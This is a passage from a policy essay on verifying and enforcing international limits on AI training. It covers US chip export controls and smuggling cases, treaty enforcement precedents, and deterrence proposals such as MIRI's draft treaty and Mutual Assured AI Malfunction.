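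Daley thinks fear of spying can create a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because software that can detect a forbidden run in a stream of data can also extract secrets from it. The inspected country must also consider what future systems might learn from the data its rival has stored.

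Engineers have tried to design checks that prove compliance without revealing secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate centre could examine private data and release only an agreed answer, such as whether a run exceeded the limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, concludes that such preparations could make the task no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed before. It recommends building a partial system early, so that governments could complete it quickly once they had the political will.

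Daley wants any verification system to let the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has yet shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that there is no need to wait for such technology, because AI companies keep secrets so badly that inspectors would reveal little a rival could not steal. Employees move between rivals, and foreign intelligence services can bribe staff or break into networks. This is partly true, but stealing secrets takes time and often yields only part of what the thief wants, while inspecting a whole lab would hand over most of it. The commentary also compares its plan to American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads. But those inspectors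 did not receive the warhead designs, and an inspector who reads a lab's code may learn how to build the model.

The United States would have more to lose from this exchange while its companies lead. That difference would matter less if both governments feared the technology more than they feared each other, which is the situation the AI Frontiers commentary describes. The commentary acknowledges that the political will is currently missing.

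Rival states have developed verification methods together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. An international group of scientists spent two decades on the monitoring system that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley thinks an equivalent for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles. It could start with unofficial exercises in which engineers test what a method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Speed is essential because a forbidden training run must be discovered before someone copies the finished model.

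Even with good tests, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Early in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were based on how much uncertainty, or how much foreign access, each government would tolerate, not on seismology. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. Washington and Beijing could make the same choice by limiting only the largest training runs and leaving smaller runs and research alone. Each could largely check the other's compliance from outside, but as training methods improved, a growing share of dangerous work would fall below the limit.

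## What has enforcing American chip export controls shown?

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and its officials meant to refuse most applications. Export controls are domestic law, so the United States did not need China's consent. The policy is the largest attempt by one great power to limit another's AI. It restricts Chinese researchers' compute but not what they work on. But enforcing a cap on training runs would also require knowing where the chips are, and the controls show how hard that is when the other side does not cooperate.

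### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. It measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023 a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China, as have some slower ones.

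A seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless they have a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they may well approve. The government can therefore loosen the controls a great deal without changing the threshold.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere with certain American technology, software or factory equipment, and nearly every advanced factory uses some. If a foreign company breaks the rule, BIS can add it to the Entity List, a blacklist that cuts it off from American goods. This is a serious threat to TSMC, which cannot make its best chips without American tools, but much less serious for a small trading company whose owners can quickly register a new one.

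### Four years of revisions

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic as quickly as the banned versions, and which could be legally exported for about a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025.

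BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,370 was just under the 2,400 threshold for a lower tier of controls. The H20 is slow at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models to answer users' questions.

| Revision | Gap it addressed | How long the gap had been open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chips with slower links; Chinese companies' branches abroad | 1 year |
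| December 2024 | Fast memory and more of the tools for making chips | 2 years |
| January 2025 | Factories making AI chips for disguised Chinese customers | 2 years |
| April 2025 | The H20 | 18 months; reopened in July |
| November 2026 | Renting chips in other countries; sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion | 4 years |

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the controls to target China's own factories, adding restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, and on more chipmaking equipment. The January 2025 rule on factories followed the discovery that TSMC had made parts for Huawei's AI processors after taking the order from another Chinese company. By one estimate, TSMC had made more than two million of these parts.

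The largest gap in the controls was rental. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could pay a data centre in Malaysia to run one. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that before the latest rule, this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. According to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by ServerNews in October 2026, the foreign compute that China rents was equivalent to a million H100s that year and would reach the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

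Congress knew about the problem. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to cover remote access, and the House passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman welcomed the new rule and said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

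The Bureau of Industry and Security finally responded to the gap with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if the sender knows the centre will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

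Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the rule's threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP but 38 days to reach 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The rule would therefore seriously hinder a frontier training run but allow a good deal of research.

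The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. Some of China's largest AI developers run such systems. A data centre's operator would have to know whether a customer was using its chips to rank videos or to train a language model, which is hard to tell from outside. Centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

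### How many chips get through

In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand because they had to judge how much smuggling went unreported. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. If those chips were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could carry out 14 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but they are scattered among many owners.

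Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian officials but much less reason to lie to Chinese ones, since the import breaks no Chinese law. At about $34,000 a chip, the average price for one large buyer in the region, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 95,000 chips. Part of the gap may be innocent, because countries differ in how they record goods that pass through a third port.

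Kondi (2026) wrote *Covert Compute* for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Using documents that name the chips, Kondi found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as part of larger contracts with obscure suppliers. Trade records showed another 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Grunewald also repeats a report by *The Information*, a technology news site, of a much larger trade. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, said she had helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China.

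| Evidence | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| University purchasing records (Kondi) | July 2025–January 2026 | 56 chips, $1.7 million |
| Shipping records (Kondi) | 2023–2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million |
| Mismatched trade statistics (Juniewicz) | 2024–2025 | About $3.2 billion |
| Reported cases and judgement (Grunewald and Fist) | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Two people's accounts (in Grunewald) | Not given | About 240,000 chips, $7.5 billion |

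The mismatch in trade figures is more than 200 times the value of everything Kondi could document. Kondi thinks the documented total almost certainly understates the trade, which is reasonable because smugglers rarely name banned chips on customs forms. The broader estimates all suggest large-scale smuggling, but none is precise enough to show whether it rose or fell after a particular rule.

### Prosecutions

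Under the second Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In one case, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

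In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling servers to China. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has a few hundred. In Singapore, the authorities accuse the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business could use and got them anyway. A seller or official could have identified some of these orders as suspicious by asking where the buyer would run the chips.

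### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, reportedly for at least $4.6 billion, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When *New York Times* reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. That is more than the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, but did not say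 how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026 (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026), 17 months after the inspection. Even then, the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS does not have to prove a crime before it blacklists a company, so it could have acted much earlier on the same grounds.

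BIS also had a quicker option, because it can send a seller an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for sales to a named customer. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia says it had received no such letter about Megaspeed when it stopped selling to the company. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every such letter since January 2025.

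On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told that committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was his first public admission of the smuggling, which he had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia began to suspect Megaspeed when that company would not let visiting staff inspect servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

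Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell servers to data centres, which rent them to others. Each seller in such a chain can follow the law and still supply a smuggler if it asks few questions about the next buyer. When asked about companies that rent out computing power, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of their users that "they're not my customers". Nvidia now offers software that helps to locate its chips, but Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

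Senator Elizabeth Warren also asked why the government had let this happen (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Part of the reason is that BIS is small. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $190 million to control exports of everything from machine tools to software. Megaspeed's reported purchases alone were about 24 times that annual budget. One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

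### Washington loosens its own rules

The government also chose to relax the controls, so a lack of staff is not the whole explanation. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many most countries could buy. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in effect for another 18 months. It would have covered Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so the November 2026 licences for those countries partly restore the controls the government had abandoned.

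American policy on selling Nvidia's chips to China changed several times in 2025. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April, then promised licences in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% share for the government. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20. Also on 8 December, prosecutors announced the Texas guilty pleas, which involved H200s.

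The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. It moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. For each product, shipments to China may not exceed half of the maker's shipments to US customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026, less than a third of what Megaspeed had bought.

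China forced the clearest American retreat. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies already on it, so that a blacklisted firm could no longer buy through a subsidiary. Ten days later China greatly widened its export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines, and most of which China refines. Its new rules covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, much as American law covers Taiwanese chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but after he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, he agreed to suspend the September rule for a year and China suspended its new controls in return.

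The United States and China were each enforcing controls against the other, and China had a supply that American factories could not quickly replace. The bargain also seems to have influenced later decisions. When journalists asked in November 2026 why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly blamed Lutnick for the delay.

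In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote-access rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, but thinks a middle path is more likely. Companies have less reason to spend money on obeying a control that the government may trade away next year.

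### Western chips in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a broader coalition, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, banned sales of chips and much other technology to Russia. Investigators at the Royal United Services Institute in London soon found about 450 kinds of foreign-made component, many of them American, in Russian weapons recovered from the battlefield. Some were old stock, but imports continued through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia's imports of goods critical to its weapons were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions.

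Many of these parts are cheap, ordinary chips that also go into washing machines and cars, and distributors worldwide stock them. AI chips should be easier to control, since few companies make them and each costs tens of thousands of dollars, but they have reached Russia too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there in five months, some of them containing Nvidia's best chips. Each server can hold eight of these chips, so the shipments may have included up to 8,900. Russia paid more for what it bought and waited longer for it, and its laboratories remain far behind. But Russia was already behind in 2022 and has also lost many of its engineers to emigration, so the controls are only part of the reason.

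### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers behave as if they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that access to chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned servers inside China, according to filings that Grunewald cites. In the filings, the servers' owner is a drone distributor and the previous seller is part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the filings. Researchers have also found signs of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Companies would be unlikely to go to this trouble if legal suppliers could provide all the compute they needed.

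Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed attributed this partly to export controls and partly to an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Chinese models were behind before the October 2022 controls, so the controls cannot have caused the whole lag.

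The best evidence on the other side comes from China's chip market. By Mills's figures for AI servers, Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese makers had 41%. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips were slower and came with worse software. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no alternative, and their purchases now fund its next designs. Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia had the same effect.

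Some of this would have happened anyway. In 2014 China set up a national fund to build a chip industry, and the next year it made self-sufficiency an official goal. Market share measures who sells the chips, not how much computing the chips do. The controls on chipmaking tools and memory still limit how many good chips Chinese factories can produce. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though other analysts thought it could make several times as many. So far the controls have probably left China with a good deal less compute than it would have had and given its chip industry a larger home market. The larger home market will matter more if Chinese factories overcome the shortage of tools.

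Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Perfect enforcement would therefore have nearly halved the compute available to Chinese developers. At the pace of improvement in methods that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, those developers would have reached the same level about eight months later. The delay might have been somewhat longer, because finding better methods also uses compute. A delay of that size is valuable to a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, but much less useful to one that wants nobody to build a dangerous system.

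## What can be done to a great power that breaks the rules?

The United States can impose chip export controls without asking anyone, and China answered them with a penalty of its own. A government that caught a rival breaking a limit on AI could also go to court or to the Security Council, impose wider sanctions, resume training that the limit forbids, or sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Governments have used all of these measures against weaker states and some of them against great powers.

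### Courts and the Security Council

Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice in 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the rebels known as the Contras. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, and stopped taking part in the case when the court ruled that it did. On 27 June 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to send the Contras another $100 million. The UN Charter lets the winner of such a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua asked, but the United States vetoed the resolution, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

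In July 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sided with the Philippines, ruling that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights across most of the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, called the ruling "null and void" and kept the artificial islands it had built on disputed reefs. Its coastguard went on blocking Philippine boats.

Russia conceded a little more. In 2013, after a protest at an Arctic oil platform, its forces seized the Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and arrested the 30 people aboard. A tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and crew for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia ignored the order, but freed the crew weeks later under a domestic amnesty and released the ship the following summer. In 2017 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay €5.4 million in damages. It refused, then settled with the Netherlands in 2019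 for €2.7 million. So a great power may partly comply when little is at stake and it can present the concession as its own decision, but neither condition would hold for a limit on frontier AI.

Courts have had more success in trade disputes. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against President Bush's tariffs on steel, the European Union prepared to tax $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. China dropped its export quotas on rare earths in 2015 after losing a WTO case. In both disputes the winners could have retaliated with the WTO's permission, and the loser's security was not at stake.

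The Security Council can't punish its permanent members, because each can veto its resolutions. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, which eleven members supported. The General Assembly then condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but it can only recommend action. The UN came closest to punishing the United States, Russia or China in 1951, when the Assembly named Communist China an aggressor in Korea and recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods. The Communist government did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, so it had no veto, but it still fought on for two more years.

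### Sanctions

The best-known count of how often sanctions work is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target gave way and again on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. In the 2007 edition, 70 of 204 cases succeeded, or 34%. The success rate was about half for sanctions aimed at a modest change of policy, 31% for those aimed at weakening another country's military, and 21% for those aimed at stopping a military adventure.

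In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted five. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge. His count would put the success rate at about 4%. Elliott replied that her team had asked whether sanctions helped, whereas Pape had asked whether they could succeed without force. Both questions are reasonable, but Pape's matters more here because force is mostly unavailable against a nuclear power.

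Counts like these mostly leave out threats that worked without being carried out. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that coercion succeeds most often at the threat stage. A known, automatic penalty for breaking an AI limit might therefore work better than the record of imposed sanctions suggests.

The sanctions on Russia since 2022 are the largest test of sanctions against a great power. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from the main international payments network and stopped buying most of its oil. Forecasters expected the Russian economy to shrink by around a tenth in 2022. It shrank by less than 2%, then grew by roughly 4% in each of the next two years, as China and India bought the oil and military orders kept factories busy. Sanctions made the war more expensive, but they did not make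 Putin withdraw. Seven months after they began, he announced the annexation of four more Ukrainian regions.

China would be a harder target than Russia. Its economy is roughly eight times as large, and the rare earths bargain of 2025 showed that it can retaliate. No coalition has tried anything comparable against the United States.

### Resuming the forbidden activity

When one party seriously breaks a treaty, the law of treaties lets the others suspend it. They can do this without a court or allies, and great powers have used this response on each other. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain informally stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after preparing in secret, and exploded more than 50 bombs by early November. The United States was testing underground within about two weeks but took nearly eight months to start a new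 series in the atmosphere.

Soviet designers learned a good deal from their head start, but America's ability to retaliate was never in doubt, and two years later the two governments signed the ban on atmospheric tests. A country with idle AI chips could restart training faster than the United States restarted atmospheric testing. But this would restore the balance only if the country could still match whatever its rival's forbidden training run had produced.

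### Sabotage and force

MIRI's draft agreement would permit both sabotage and military force, and Scher and colleagues give precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet virus to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 an American-led campaign bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. As a precedent for penalising a state that has already left a treaty, they cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. None of the targets was a great power, and the results were still mixed. Iran replaced its centrifuges after Stuxnet, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

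The closest historical case of one great power considering such an attack on another involves China's nuclear programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified records that American officials discussed destroying the programme in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out Moscow about helping. The Americans decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but no attack followed. China had no bomb during the first episode and very few during the second, so attacking a great power's AI programme today would be far more dangerous.

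Covert sabotage is less far-fetched. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, the US military cut off internet access to a Russian company that spread political propaganda online, and Russia did not openly retaliate. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of American infrastructure, in some cases for at least five years, so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. Both governments plainly have some ability to interfere with each other's data centres, but stopping a determined great power from developing a technology for years would be much harder than cutting off one company's internet access for a day.

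### If the first to break the limit wins

In all these cases the injured state could still respond a year later. Limits on AI may be harder to enforce than arms control because breaking them could remove that chance. In the repeated game described earlier, a state keeps its promise because it would lose something in later rounds if it cheated. If the first state to pass the limit gains a lead that nobody can overcome, the later rounds no longer matter to it, and sanctions or a court case would come too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such a lead a "strategic monopoly".

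This argument holds only if the rule-breaker gets well ahead and turns its lead into military dominance before anyone copies or steals the technology. Its leaders must also expect to keep control of what they build, and the other powers must fail to notice or to act in time.

There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that progress may stay gradual, that China could probably steal an American model, and that a country could harden its nuclear forces enough to strike back whatever its rival's AI could do. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and didn't stop Stalin from blockading Berlin partway through, although the United States had only about 50 bombs at the time, which weakens the evidence. A July 2026 paper from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests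 that countries or firms that reach advanced AI later than their rivals could still pull ahead if they cope better with the accidents and disruption that follow.

The argument that a state could gain a decisive lead depends mainly on AI systems doing AI research without people, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the United States and China were probably only months apart, but think a recursion could make that gap enormous. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. A five-year lead in weapons research would be a grave threat, though factories would still have to build the weapons, and before relying on them a state would need to be very sure it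 could disable every enemy submarine.

Whether others would see a breach in time to stop it depends on how long the breach takes. MIRI's draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the governing council then ordered an inspection at once, the state would have 24 hours to open the site, so inspectors would enter after about six days. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes about a month, which would leave some three weeks to stop it. A run just over the draft's limit would finish within hours, but it is unlikely to be decisive.

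It is harder to estimate how long a recursion would take, and nobody has observed one. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has argued that it could finish in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find each other's progress harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors allow, and the evidence on verification supports this.

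One way to gain time is to make the rules apply earlier. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow or stop specified work when those signs appear. A state that ignored the signs would be in breach while its rivals still had time to respond.

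### Would states enforce a ban out of fear?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a state would gain nothing by breaking a ban, because superintelligence would kill everyone, as they claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they call AI development "a race to suicide". They think leaders who understood this would keep the treaty and help to enforce it, just as North Korea built nuclear weapons but has not used them. They concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are far too optimistic.

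A simple calculation shows how much a leader's decision to break an agreement depends on the odds of each outcome. Suppose the leader values keeping the agreement at 0, winning the race at +100, being caught and stopped at −20, and losing control of the system at −1,000. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their exact values.

| Chance of losing control | Value of an attempt nobody stops | Chance of being stopped that would deter it |
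|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | above 83% |
| 5% | 45 | above 69% |
| 10% | −10 | none needed |

A leader who puts the danger at 5% will cheat unless others are likely to detect it, but at 10% the same leader would not cheat even in perfect secrecy. With these values, the threshold for not cheating even in secret is about 9%, which is within the range that experts give for the real risk. Persuading leaders of the danger could therefore replace a great deal of enforcement. But a leader who cares less about catastrophe, or trusts the country's own engineers more, will have a higher threshold.

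The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the main counter-argument, that states will race even when they think catastrophe is likely, because they see certain defeat as worse. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize. In the example, suppose the rival is already racing, being dominated is worth −100, and the risk of extinction is 10% whatever the leader does. Staying out is then worth −190, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth −100, so the leader joins. But if a second racer raised the risk to 20%, joining would be worth −200, and staying out would be slightly better. The Lowy argument is strong when a state believes that its rival is already racing and that its own entry adds little risk. If both states are holding back and each puts the risk at 10%, neither gains by starting.

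### What MIRI's draft would allow

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on enforcement as well as fear. If its council finds a violation, it may demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

Any party may take such action on credible evidence, without the council's approval. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must come after milder steps such as sanctions. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. A state that leaves the agreement must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it can still be attacked if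 it later works towards superintelligence. No arms treaty with the great powers has had a withdrawal clause like this.

Under this draft, the offender cannot veto the response, as it could in the Security Council. But Washington and Beijing would each have to sign a text that permits the other to bomb its data centres and forbids it to retaliate. A government that had already broken the agreement by training a forbidden model would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one on any ordinary reading.

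*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, has the same powers to respond but a different council. Five of the council's 15 seats are for the permanent members of the Security Council, and a simple majority can order an inspection. The United States or China could therefore lose a vote about its own territory. This would make the treaty easier to enforce, but it would also be harder to get the two countries to sign it.

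Scher and colleagues also mention penalties that the parties could build in beforehand, though they left these out of the draft itself. American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's monitored chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. The parties could also put key data centres in third countries, which could seize them. These ideas deserve more attention than the air strikes, because they would reduce what a cheat could gain and would not start a war. However, they would not affect hidden chips, and neither army would want its rival to be able to disable its computers.

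They also considered destroying existing chips and shutting down the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade to rebuild, which would give everyone else time to respond. They preferred instead to let people keep using today's AI, and accepted that a state that cheated could move much faster.

### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers would threaten each other's AI projects with or without an agreement. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this. The threat is at least physically possible, because the large data centres that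 frontier AI needs are hard to hide or bury and the companies that run them have poor security.

Wildeford and Delaney answer that nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable and retaliation almost certain, whereas AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Sabotage might also fail, or the victim might rebuild somewhere safer. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that deterrence works only if there is some level of progress that rivals can both detect and interrupt in time. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it stops or others wreck it, so it has little reason to stop.

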